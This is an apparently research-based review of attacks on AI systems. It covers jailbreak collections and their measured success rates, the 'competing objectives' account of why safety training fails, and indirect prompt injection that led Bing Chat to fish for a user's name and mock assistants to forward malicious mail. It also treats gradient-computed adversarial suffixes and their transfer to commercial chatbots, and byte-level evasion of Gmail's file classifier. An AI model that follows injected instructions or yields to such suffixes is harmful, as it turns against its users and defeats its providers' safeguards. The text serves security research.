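Whether attackers compute gradients depends partly on whether they can get the model's weights. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who worked with AI in industry about this kind of access. They recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for AI practitioners. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and each participant answered the technical ones about a single project. The most important questions were whether a third party could access the training data, the model's parameters, the test data and the outputs, and how many outputs a third party could request over the model's lifetime.

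In 4.1 per cent of cases (about 11 of the 271 people in the sample), outsiders had the weights and a way to submit inputs, which is enough for white-box evasion. In another 34.6 per cent (about 94 people), outsiders could submit inputs, which is enough for black-box evasion, but did not have the weights. These figures describe only access; nobody attacked the systems, and some might have withstood an attack.

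Grosse and colleagues also compared the number of queries that practitioners allowed with the number that published attacks needed. They used 11 papers on black-box evasion from an earlier comparison and 40 papers on model extraction from a survey of that field.

| Queries an outsider could make | Black-box evasion papers needing this many | Model extraction papers needing this many | Practitioners reporting this limit |
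|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 2 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 8 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 1 | 16 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | – | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | All 11 would fit | All 40 would fit | 15.6% |
| No answer | | | 19.1% |

Eight of the 11 evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a limit that fewer than one practitioner in 20 reported. Most practitioners allowed no queries, very few or an unlimited number. This mismatch matters less than it appears to, because an attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where the limit is higher. About 29 per cent of the sample allowed at least 100 queries, while an attack that needed fewer than 100 could reach about 44 per cent. Reducing the number of queries to below 100 would therefore extend an attack's reach by about half, and Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks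 with such small budgets. They also recommend studying transfer when the attacker knows neither the model nor its data, since some systems accept inputs from outsiders without showing them the result.

These percentages probably understate the share of finished products that customers could query. Grosse and colleagues counted clients as insiders, along with employees, so a company that sells predictions could have answered that third parties had no access, even though any paying customer could attack it. Also, only 51.7 per cent of the participants had models in production, so some of the closed systems may have been closed because they weren't finished.

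The white-box figure may also be too low, because it depends on what practitioners knew about their own systems. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2021) found that 41 per cent of mobile apps that ran machine learning models on the customer's phone did nothing to protect those models. Grosse and colleagues warn that real systems may be more exposed than the practitioners' answers indicate.

The sample leaned towards Europe and North America, and only 201 people answered every question. Grosse and colleagues put the margin of error at about 6 percentage points, which is larger than the white-box figure. White-box access was evidently much rarer than black-box access in this group, but the survey isn't precise enough to distinguish a true share of 2 per cent from one of 8 per cent.

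### What missing evidence can prove

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* makes a weaker claim than its title. Its last sentence before the acknowledgements says that perhaps real attackers do compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it yet". In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues called for forensic methods that could determine how someone had made an altered input. Until such methods are in common use, a company that finds an altered input can seldom tell whether the attacker computed the change or guessed it.

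Incident records have the same weakness. A gradient attack appears in them only if the victim noticed the failure, recognised it as an attack, worked out the method and decided to publish. The search of the AI Incident Database also missed any report that didn't use one of two technical terms. *Position* (2024), a paper on how to report AI security incidents, notes that there was still no agreement on what a report should contain, and that for many known weaknesses nobody knew whether attackers had exploited them. In their survey, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers because they were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale.

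An earlier survey by Grosse and other colleagues had already recorded cases of poisoning and evasion that practitioners had encountered. Those cases show that attackers were interested in machine-learning systems, but not that they used gradients. Later papers have tended to repeat the 2022 finding. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which deals with network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues to support the view that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients. It adds a reason to expect such attacks to be rare in that field, which is that outsiders can neither see the model nor query it, but it does not report a new search for them.

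The positive evidence is stronger. Phishers had some success with blurred logos, and contestants used their knowledge of web pages to beat every detector. Microsoft later reported a similar experience from testing its generative products. These cases support the claim that attackers often don't need gradients, and attackers usually avoid difficult methods they don't need. But the claim holds only while simple methods work. If a company stopped all of them, its attackers would have more reason to use gradients, and its records from earlier years would be a poor guide to what they did next.

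For the same reason, the evidence does not refute the case for testing defences against an attacker with full access. That case concerns what a system could withstand, not what people have tried so far. Apruzzese and colleagues say researchers may reasonably assume such an attacker. They object only when reviewers reject a defence because it addresses a weaker, more common attacker. One of their own reviewers accepted defences against attackers who can only send queries, provided the defences don't depend on secrecy.

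Almost all of this evidence concerns classifiers, and most of it predates public chatbots. The phishing pages date from July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. The survey came later, but Grosse and colleagues excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. A phisher or spammer may also wait days for a sign that a hidden system has reacted, and may never get one, while a chatbot user sees the answer within seconds.

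## Late 2022 to 2023: chatbots that anyone could question

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI (2022) warned at launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions" and that the content filter around it would miss some harmful content and block some harmless content. It asked users to report harmful outputs and ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits. Users got past the safety features in less than a day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022).

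In 2016, attacking a hosted model meant writing a program to send it hundreds or thousands of images. An attack on ChatGPT, by contrast, could be a paragraph of ordinary English. The attacker could type it in, see from the answer whether it worked, and post it on a forum for others to paste.

In response, OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, according to an article quoted by Willison (2023). Its researchers used one chatbot to attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, a form of the adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues had tried on handwritten digits.

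In February 2023 Microsoft (2023) launched a new version of its search engine Bing with a chatbot, usually known as Bing Chat. It combined web search with GPT-4, a model that OpenAI did not release publicly until March. Bing Chat read web pages to answer questions, so its input included text written by strangers. Fortune (2023) quoted Microsoft as saying that it didn't "entirely envision" people using the chatbot for entertainment. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early testers, Microsoft limited them to 5 exchanges per conversation and 50 per day because very long chats could confuse the model. The limit would have slowed some attackers, although it was not a security measure. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would take 20 days at 50 a day, but someone who pastes in a jailbreak that already works may need only one query.

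### Jailbreaks collected from forums

Apruzzese and colleagues had found hardly any records of real attacks on machine learning, but people who wrote jailbreaks often published them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six groups on the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The team counted 1,405 of them, or 9.3 per cent, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags users had given their posts. Three people then independently labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed.

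The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which had shared only one, and Shen and colleagues conclude that most of the people who wrote them were amateurs. The users of 28 accounts kept working on jailbreaks for over 100 days, and the most active account shared 36 in 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection, so the collection probably misses some private jailbreaks.

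To measure success rates, the team chose 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 largest families of similar prompts. GPT-4 wrote 30 questions for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's policy restricted. The team asked each model every question five times with each jailbreak, for a total of 107,250 queries per model (55 × 13 × 30 × 5). They tested fixed versions of three commercial models and three open-weight ones, so the results describe the models rather than the ChatGPT website, where account rules also apply.

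| Model | Questions answered without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak, average | With the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM (open-weight) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Vicuna (open-weight) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |
| Dolly (open-weight) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |

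The averages understate the jailbreaks' effect because they include restricted uses that most of the models usually helped with even without a jailbreak, such as legal advice, financial advice and political campaigning. GPT-3.5 answered 5.3 per cent of questions about illegal activity without a jailbreak, 51.7 per cent with an average one and all of them with the best. On political campaigning, jailbreaks lowered its rate from 96.7 to 89.6 per cent. In one case, the jailbreak had the model play a character who wasn't interested in writing campaign emails.

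ChatGLM, one of the six language models under test, also served as the judge, labelling whether each response answered the question. Its labels matched human labels on 89.8 per cent of a sample of 400.

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment on later versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate hardly changed between March and June 2023, but it fell to 10.3 per cent in the version of 6 November, where the best of the 55 jailbreaks reached only 47.7 per cent. The new version answered as many restricted questions as before when they were asked without a jailbreak, and it refused even simple arithmetic when the question came with one of the blocked jailbreaks. OpenAI had therefore apparently added an unannounced safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. Rewording the best jailbreak automatically raised its success rate again, to as much as 85.7 per cent. Three jailbreaks from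 smaller families still worked more than 80 per cent of the time without any rewording.

Separate content filters helped less than the November update. OpenAI's moderation service, which checks a model's responses, reduced the average success rate on the March version by 9.1 percentage points, and two filters from other companies reduced it by 3.0 and 1.9 points. The team reported its findings to OpenAI, three developers of open-weight models and FlowGPT, a website where people shared many of the prompts. When the team submitted the paper, only LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, had acknowledged the report, though FlowGPT's security team was investigating.

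This is much better evidence of how real attackers behave than anyone had for image classifiers. It shows that hundreds of people wrote working attacks without computing a gradient. It is poor evidence of harm, though, because nobody can tell from a forum post what its readers went on to ask the chatbots.

### Why safety training fails

Companies first train a chatbot's underlying model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, often using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the company trains the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

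*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a request that the model cannot refuse without doing badly at the first two. The second is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse requests in that form.

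They tested these ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Their attacker had black-box access through a chat interface and could not change the system prompt or earlier messages. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety tests, and tried each with about 30 methods. They read and labelled the responses themselves, counting a response as a success if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate.

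Without a jailbreak, GPT-4 complied with 3 per cent of the requests and Claude with none. The best single method succeeded on 94 per cent of them with GPT-4 and 84 per cent with Claude. For every request, at least one of 28 methods worked on each model. Wei and colleagues call trying the methods until one works an adaptive attack, though it takes at most 28 prompts per request and no knowledge of the defence. On 317 new requests that both models had refused, an attacker who tried only the three best methods would have succeeded on 96 per cent with GPT-4 and 99 per cent with Claude.

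Control tests gave the first explanation some support. When the researchers replaced the part of a prompt meant to create the conflict, success rates on GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent for one method and from 25 per cent to zero for another. GPT-3.5 resisted some complicated attacks that worked on GPT-4, apparently because it couldn't interpret them, which supports the second explanation. A more capable model can have weaknesses that a less capable one lacks, and Wei and colleagues argue that larger models and more data won't solve the problem by themselves. They also argue that safeguards must be about as capable as the model they protect, since a simple filter can't block a request that it can't interpret.

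Training against known attacks had mixed results. The forum jailbreak that worked best on GPT-4 succeeded 75 per cent of the time on that model but never on Claude, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Other methods still worked on Claude.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models' weights and training details secret, Wei and colleagues could confirm their explanations only indirectly. They told both companies before publishing, received acknowledgements, and left the prompts for their strongest attacks out of the paper. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two explanations a prominent hypothesis but says the reasons for these failures are still poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports new evidence for mismatched generalisation from combining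 attacks that a model could resist individually.

### An attacker who never talks to the model

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied how outsiders could attack an application's honest users, and coined the term "indirect prompt injection" for such attacks.

The researchers tested the idea on Bing Chat, on the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot, and on mock applications they had built with OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar, where it read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in pages stored on their own computer and opened them in Edge, so no other user could come across the attack. The mock applications could search, read and send email, consult an address book and save notes, but all their data was invented.

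Bing Chat followed the hidden instructions. In one test it asked the user about their work, learned their name, and tried to persuade them to open a link that would have passed the name to the attacker. In others it promoted a fake prize, gave false summaries of search results or failed to answer. A mock email assistant forwarded the malicious message to people in the address book. Another mock application saved the instructions in its notes and followed them again when it read the notes in a later session. The attack on Copilot was less reliable, and was much less effective in larger programs.

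At the time, Bing Chat ended the conversation if a user typed a known jailbreak, but the same kind of text worked when it came from a web page. Microsoft seemed to be filtering users' messages and the model's replies, but not the text the model retrieved. The limit of five exchanges didn't stop the attack either, because the attacker wasn't part of the conversation.

Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks were possible on a real product in early 2023, but they did not measure how often the attacks would have worked on real people. In a live conversation, the result depends on what the user asks, whether the model keeps following the instructions, and whether the user believes it. Some of the model's attempts at persuasion were too blatant to be convincing. Many of the prompts worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left in their spelling mistakes to show how little skill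 the attacks required. They reported the weakness to OpenAI and Microsoft.

### An image classifier in 2017 and a chatbot in 2023

Both kinds of attack on chatbots differ from the image attacks of 2013 to 2017 in nearly every part of the threat model.

| | Image classifier, 2017 | Chatbot attacked by its user, 2023 | Chatbot attacked by an outsider, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A wrong label | An answer that the provider trained the model to refuse | Control over what the application tells its user or does for them |
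| Limit on the input | Small changes to the pixels of an existing image | Almost any text, but no changes to the system prompt or earlier messages | Text in a page or message that the application will read, preferably unnoticed by the user |
| Measure of success | The label differs from the known correct one | A judge decides whether the answer fulfils the request | Depends on the user's behaviour |
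| Skill | Programming and some mathematics | Writing, or copying and pasting | Writing, and getting the application to read the text |
| Cost | Computing time, or hundreds to thousands of queries | As little as one free query | A web page or an email |
| Victim | Whoever relies on the label | Anyone harmed by what the user does with the answer | The honest user |

Unlike a fooled classifier, which makes a mistake, a jailbroken chatbot may be working correctly, because the attacker wants it to use an ability that it already has. Better training makes a classifier's mistakes rarer, but it can make a jailbroken chatbot more useful to a criminal.

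The limit on changes mattered because it let researchers define a robust classifier as one that gives the correct label for every image within a fixed distance of the original. No such distance exists for a chatbot's user, so a defender can't say precisely which inputs the model ought to withstand. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a malicious user doesn't need to be stealthy, though an outsider may face stricter constraints. The average jailbreak in Shen and colleagues' collection was 555 tokens long and didn't need to pass for an innocent question.

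Success also became harder to measure than it was with classifiers, where a program can compare the model's label with the correct one. Shen and colleagues used a language model to judge the chatbots' answers, Wei and colleagues read the answers themselves, and Carlini and colleagues searched the output for particular offensive words. The search counted one response as a success even though the model, after swearing at the user, said it was joking and politely offered to help. Because these papers measured success differently, their success rates can't be compared directly.

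Attacks came to require less skill and cost less mostly because people shared jailbreak prompts. Many jailbreaks work with almost any question, whereas an alteration made to one photograph attacks only that photograph, so thousands of people can use a prompt that one person wrote. Five of the prompts that Shen and colleagues tested worked more than 95 per cent of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Writing a new jailbreak may be harder than copying one, and researchers began to study how people do it. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study of 92 people with varied expertise, whose methods informed a tool for generating jailbreaks automatically.

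People who attacked chatbots differed less from earlier attackers than from the attackers described in earlier research. Like the phishers who blurred logos in 2022, they didn't need mathematics. Chatbots gave people without technical skills a target that answered them directly, which brought the attacks that researchers studied closer to the ones people actually used.

### Text optimisers too weak to serve as a test

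In mid-2023, researchers with full access to a language model could not attack it as successfully as forum users did, even though their access should have let them do at least as well. Automated attacks were difficult because words can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can. A program has to search through combinations of tokens, with the gradient as only a rough guide.

Carlini and colleagues tested two such programs, ARCA and GBDA, on open-weight models. With white-box access, the programs could insert 30 tokens into a user's message to try to make the model produce a chosen offensive phrase of one to three tokens. Against Vicuna, which had some safety training, the stronger program, ARCA, succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time. Yet the forum jailbreaks tested by Shen and colleagues worked on a version of Vicuna 65.6 per cent of the time on average. The two studies had different goals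 and judges, so their success rates can't be compared exactly. But in tests of image classifiers, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a warning that the white-box test is too weak.

Carlini and colleagues checked this directly by giving the programs problems that they knew had solutions. They took pieces of text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2, an older and smaller OpenAI model, produced next. They then chose an output that appeared only about once in a million tries, so they knew that at least one input produced it. The program had to find that input or another that worked.

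ARCA solved 11.1 per cent of these problems and GBDA 3.1 per cent. With ten times as many tokens to use, ARCA solved 30.6 per cent and GBDA 9.5 per cent. If a program misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure to find any doesn't show that a model is safe. The argument for white-box testing depends on a strong search, which these programs did not provide.

Some readers misread the paper by Carlini and colleagues. *Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey published in September 2023, cites it as evidence that models with safety training can "effectively counter a wide range of (white-box) NLP attacks" (NLP stands for natural language processing). Carlini and colleagues reported this result only to explain why it should not reassure anyone.

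They also attacked models that accept images along with text. Here they could compute gradients from the model's output back to the pixels, as in the work of 2013 and 2014. They altered images to make four open research systems produce offensive text, and succeeded every time within 500 steps. They did not test a commercial product because GPT-4's image feature was not yet publicly available.

The image results showed that safety training had not removed the harmful behaviour, since some input could still bring it out. They did not prove that a text input could do the same, because a model converts an image into numbers that need not correspond to any words. In their June 2023 paper, Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text optimiser might make these models produce harmful output. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language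 Models* (2023) presented a text attack that worked even on some commercial chatbots.

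## 2023 to 2026: whether attacks computed on open models work on commercial ones

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced the better text optimiser that Carlini and colleagues had expected in July 2023. Andy Zou led the six-person team, which included Carlini. Their program tries to find the suffix, a short string of tokens added to the end of a harmful request, that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing, because a model that has begun to agree usually goes on to comply. The program uses the gradient to pick promising tokens, tries them and keeps the best.

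The program got Vicuna, an open-weight chatbot, to write an exact harmful text, chosen in advance, in 88 of 100 cases. GBDA, an earlier attack that Carlini and colleagues had found too weak, succeeded in none. The program could also compute one suffix for many requests. A suffix computed for 25 requests worked on 98 per cent of new requests to Vicuna, and one computed on Llama 2, Meta's open-weight chatbot, worked on 84 per cent of new requests to that model.

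Zou and colleagues then tried their suffixes with 388 harmful requests on five commercial models, to which they had only black-box access. Their surrogates were two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. They computed two suffixes on the Vicuna models and one on all four surrogates, then made a fourth by joining the first three.

| Target | No suffix | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of the four suffixes |
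|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column assumes an attacker who sends each request up to four times, far fewer queries than earlier black-box attacks used. PaLM 2's figures are not comparable with the others, because the team sampled eight answers to every prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. An answer counted as complying if it made a reasonable attempt at the task, and a person sometimes had to decide. Later critics described the judging method as a brittle search for set phrases.

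GPT-3.5 may have been an unusually easy target. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5, and attacks on image models were already known to transfer well between a model and its copies. Zou and colleagues suggested testing this explanation by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. It can't explain every result in the table, though, since attacks succeeded about as often on Claude 1 as on GPT-4 once Guanaco was among the surrogates. Claude 2's low rate may be partly due to a content filter in its chat interface.

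The computed text also worked better with some human help. A team member reworded each request that had failed on GPT-3.5 by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and nearly all of them then succeeded.

Zou and colleagues shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication and expected the examples they printed to stop working. Blocking those examples would not have stopped anyone from computing new ones. Outsiders also could not reliably find out what the companies had changed, which made the experiment hard to repeat.

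### Suffixes that failed on other models

The 2023 results led many researchers to believe that a suffix computed on one model would work on almost any other. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested this on 13 open-weight models. They used the same search and kinds of surrogate as the 2023 work, and computed three suffixes for each group of surrogates, allowing up to 24 hours for each. Each suffix had to work for 25 harmful requests, and they used the same requests to test it on the other models. Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, judged the responses.

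They reported the gain from a suffix, which is the success rate with it minus the success rate without it. This matters when a model already answers some of the requests. GPT-4's 46.9 per cent in the 2023 table would be a gain of 38.9 points, because GPT-4 complied 8 per cent of the time with no suffix.

The average gain from the suffixes was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B (7B means 7 billion weights). Developers had trained these three for safety with RLHF or a simpler relative, direct preference optimisation. Suffixes did better on some models without that training, including Guanaco and MPT, but not on all.

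Meade and colleagues next used the preference-trained models as surrogates, alone and in pairs. No suffix transferred consistently, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. Many also failed on the model they were computed on. On Llama 2 13B, the average gain was 4 percentage points. Two of the three suffixes computed on both Llama 2 models together produced no harmful answers from either.

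So some attacks that appeared not to transfer had failed earlier, because the search hadn't found a suffix that worked even on the surrogate model. Meade and colleagues stressed how much results varied between runs, and asked researchers to report how many runs they had made and how many models they had tried. That is a fair criticism of the 2023 paper, whose transfer results rest on three computed suffixes.

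They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and saw little transfer to GPT-4, which does not contradict those results. They gave both findings little weight because they could not see OpenAI's filters or system prompts, and OpenAI might have patched the models. The abstract of a later version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, makes the more careful claim that suffixes are "not consistently transferable".

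Carlini and colleagues had attacked models directly with altered images, and their success made images seem a more promising route. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes image attacks that seldom transferred from one model to another. It also sorts earlier image attacks by whether they had transferred, and marks mixed or unclear results separately.

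### Explanations from inside the models

By 2025 researchers were asking why some suffixes transfer and most don't. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) computed 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four open-weight models with 1 to 13 billion weights. They then tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, for 990,000 tests per model. Another language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 98.65 per cent of the time.

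Their analysis uses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes on the way to an answer. Earlier researchers had found that one direction in these numbers goes with refusing:

v = (average activations for harmful requests) − (average activations for harmless requests).

Adding v to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer harmful ones. If a is the list of activations for a request alone and a′ the list for the same request with a suffix, the suffix's push away from refusal is

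push = a·v − a′·v.

For example, suppose the activations were two numbers instead of thousands, and v were (1, 0). If a suffix changes a request's activations from (6, 2) to (1, 5), the push is 6 − 1 = 5. The activations also move by 3 in a direction unrelated to refusal. In a second model, the same suffix might lower the first number only from 6 to 5. The push would then be 1, and the model would probably still refuse.

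Suffixes that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction were more likely to transfer. Requests that started with a low value along that direction were easier to attack, and a large shift perpendicular to it helped in some models. Similarity in meaning between a new request and the one for which the suffix was computed explained less than 5 per cent of the variation in success. Ball and colleagues raised the success rates of existing attacks by altering them based on these findings, which is some evidence that the relationships are causal.

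Suffixes computed on Llama 3.2, which was hard to attack, transferred better to the more easily attacked Qwen 2.5 than Qwen's suffixes did to Llama. This could mean that computing suffixes on a resistant model produces stronger ones, or only that almost any suffix works on Qwen.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, instead studied how a model infers the intent of a request. They removed pieces of the input one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the model's inference. In their worked example on Llama 2 7B, the two words that revealed the harmful purpose accounted for 58 per cent of the effect. When they added a suffix computed on that model, the suffix accounted for 63 per cent and the two words for about 7 per cent each, and the model overlooked the harmful purpose and complied.

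On Llama 2 13B the same suffix accounted for only 35 per cent. The two words regained much of their influence, and the larger model refused. Lin and colleagues conclude that the search overfits, meaning the text it finds depends on accidental details of the surrogate's weights. When they swapped the two halves of the suffix, its share fell from 63 to 40 per cent even on the model it came from.

These percentages come from a single request, but other results agree with them. Meade and colleagues had found no reliable transfer between the same two models. Zou and colleagues had noticed that success against commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, while the suffix was still slowly improving on the surrogates. In Suya and colleagues' tests of image attacks, by contrast, success against the target kept rising as the search went on.

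The two explanations are compatible, since an overfitted suffix could be one whose push is large in the surrogate and small in other models. Nobody outside the companies can check either explanation on a commercial model, because that requires internal measurements.

### Stronger attacks in 2026, but little more transfer

Better searches have since made it much easier to attack open models directly. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a separate suffix for each request and succeeded every time on Llama 2 7B, compared with 54 per cent of the time for the 2023 method. They also computed one general suffix on Vicuna 7B and sent it to four commercial models. Language models and people judged the answers.

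*Snare* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a defence, used three surrogates and 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored the answers, and only the top score counted as a success.

| Source and method | Surrogate | GPT-3.5 Turbo | A later OpenAI model | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023 method | Vicuna 7B | 30% | 0% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 4% (1.5 Flash), 0% (2 Flash) |
| Xu, Li and colleagues, new method | Vicuna 7B | 82% | 8% (GPT-4 Turbo) | 6% (1.5 Flash), 4% (2 Flash) |
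| Du and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% | 4% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 22% (2.0 Flash) |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 14% | 11% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 20% (2.0 Flash) |
| Du and colleagues | Vicuna 13B | 2% | 3% (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 1% (2.0 Flash) |

The results for GPT-3.5 Turbo range from 2 to 82 per cent, even though the lowest and highest both come from suffixes computed on a version of Vicuna. The search method and the judge differed, and perhaps the exact version of the target did too. A claim that suffixes do or don't transfer to "GPT-3.5" therefore means little without those details.

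Success on the surrogate poorly predicted success on commercial models. An attack designed to transfer worked 81 per cent of the time on the undefended Vicuna 13B and 38 per cent on Llama 3 8B, yet the suffixes computed on Llama did far better on all three commercial models. Because both sets of suffixes were tested on the same targets, this supports the idea that a resistant surrogate yields stronger suffixes. However, it is only one comparison, and the two surrogates differ in many other ways.

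All five commercial targets were old by the time these papers appeared. GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from March 2023, and even the newest, GPT-4.1 Mini, came out in April 2025. None was its maker's leading model in 2026. Apart from the 82 per cent on GPT-3.5 Turbo, every rate in the table is 30 per cent or lower, and most are below 10. The experiments didn't test newer models, though it would be reasonable to expect those to resist the attacks at least as well. Age doesn't fully explain the results, since two of Du and colleagues' three sets of suffixes succeeded more often on Gemini 2.0 Flash than on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

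Du and colleagues also tested whether attacks transfer from a model to a lightly retrained copy. The retraining left the original weights unchanged and added new ones, at most about 0.1 per cent of the total. Suffixes computed on the original model often worked on that model, but their success rate on the copy was zero for all three models tested.

This is weaker evidence about ordinary retraining than it seems, because Du and colleagues designed the copies to resist this kind of attack. Retraining a model to improve customer service may not give the same protection. Their success rate also excludes any jailbreak that the defender could trace from rare tokens in the suffix, so a transfer rate of zero doesn't prove that the copy refused every request. When they used the same attack directly on the defended copies, 91 of 300 attempts got a harmful answer, but the reported rate was zero because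 all 91 were traceable.

### Gmail and an exact copy

An attack prepared offline did work against one product in everyday use, though it fooled a classifier, not a generative model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment for malware. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the wrong scanner examines it and may miss any malware.

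Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was running the same ones, so the surrogate was an exact copy of the target and the attack was white-box for that component. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, adapted the 2023 suffix search to change bytes in a file instead of tokens in a prompt. They tested seven common file formats and kept the files working. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika 90 per cent of the time.

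With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers then sent an altered malicious PDF to another account they owned, and Gmail delivered it. The file also had to get past some simpler checks, and not every recipient's computer could have opened it. The delivery proves that the attack was possible, but one file is not enough to estimate how often it would have worked.

Nasr and colleagues also tested a slightly inaccurate surrogate by training a second Magika that differed only in its random starting point and the order of its training data. With 10 changed bytes, attacks computed on one version misled the other 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent when the attacker had the exact weights. An attacker could close most of this gap by training more surrogates and finding changes that misled all of them. Even when the target secretly read different parts of each file, attacks prepared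 on up to 4,096 surrogates succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

This probably explains much of the contrast with chatbots. Magika is small and reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, and the team could collect 20 million training files from sources similar to Google's. An outsider with enough computing power can train many close relatives of such a model. Nobody outside OpenAI can train even one close relative of GPT-4 from scratch, so attackers have to use whatever open models exist. (A company that builds its product on an open-weight model gives up this advantage.)

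Google eventually fixed this by scrambling each file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of a standard encryption method. A well-equipped attacker then had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20 per cent of the time. The defence adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google put it into Gmail. It follows Kerckhoffs' principle in relying on a small secret, although replacing the key means retraining the model. An attacker who obtained the key and weights, or could send a very large number of queries, might still succeed.

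Nasr and colleagues answer Apruzzese and colleagues by presenting Magika as a case in which a real attacker would have had good reason to compute gradients, but they do not report that any criminal did so.

### Three things that "it transfers" can mean

Researchers use "transfer" for at least three claims, and each needs its own experiment.

In the narrowest sense, an attack transfers if the same text works on a second model. Researchers test this by sending that model the identical suffix and counting the harmful answers. In 2023, such suffixes worked on GPT-3.5 and, less often, on several other commercial models. They have worked only occasionally on the later models that researchers have tried.

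A second claim is that another model has the same kind of weakness, even if different text is needed to exploit it. Testing this requires running the search again on that model. On Llama 2 7B, suffixes computed on other models brought Meade and colleagues no gain on average, but Xu, Li and colleagues succeeded every time with suffixes computed on Llama 2 itself. A company that measures a low transfer rate therefore knows that attackers lack a good surrogate for its model, but an effective suffix may still exist. If the weights are secret, only the company can run the search that would find one.

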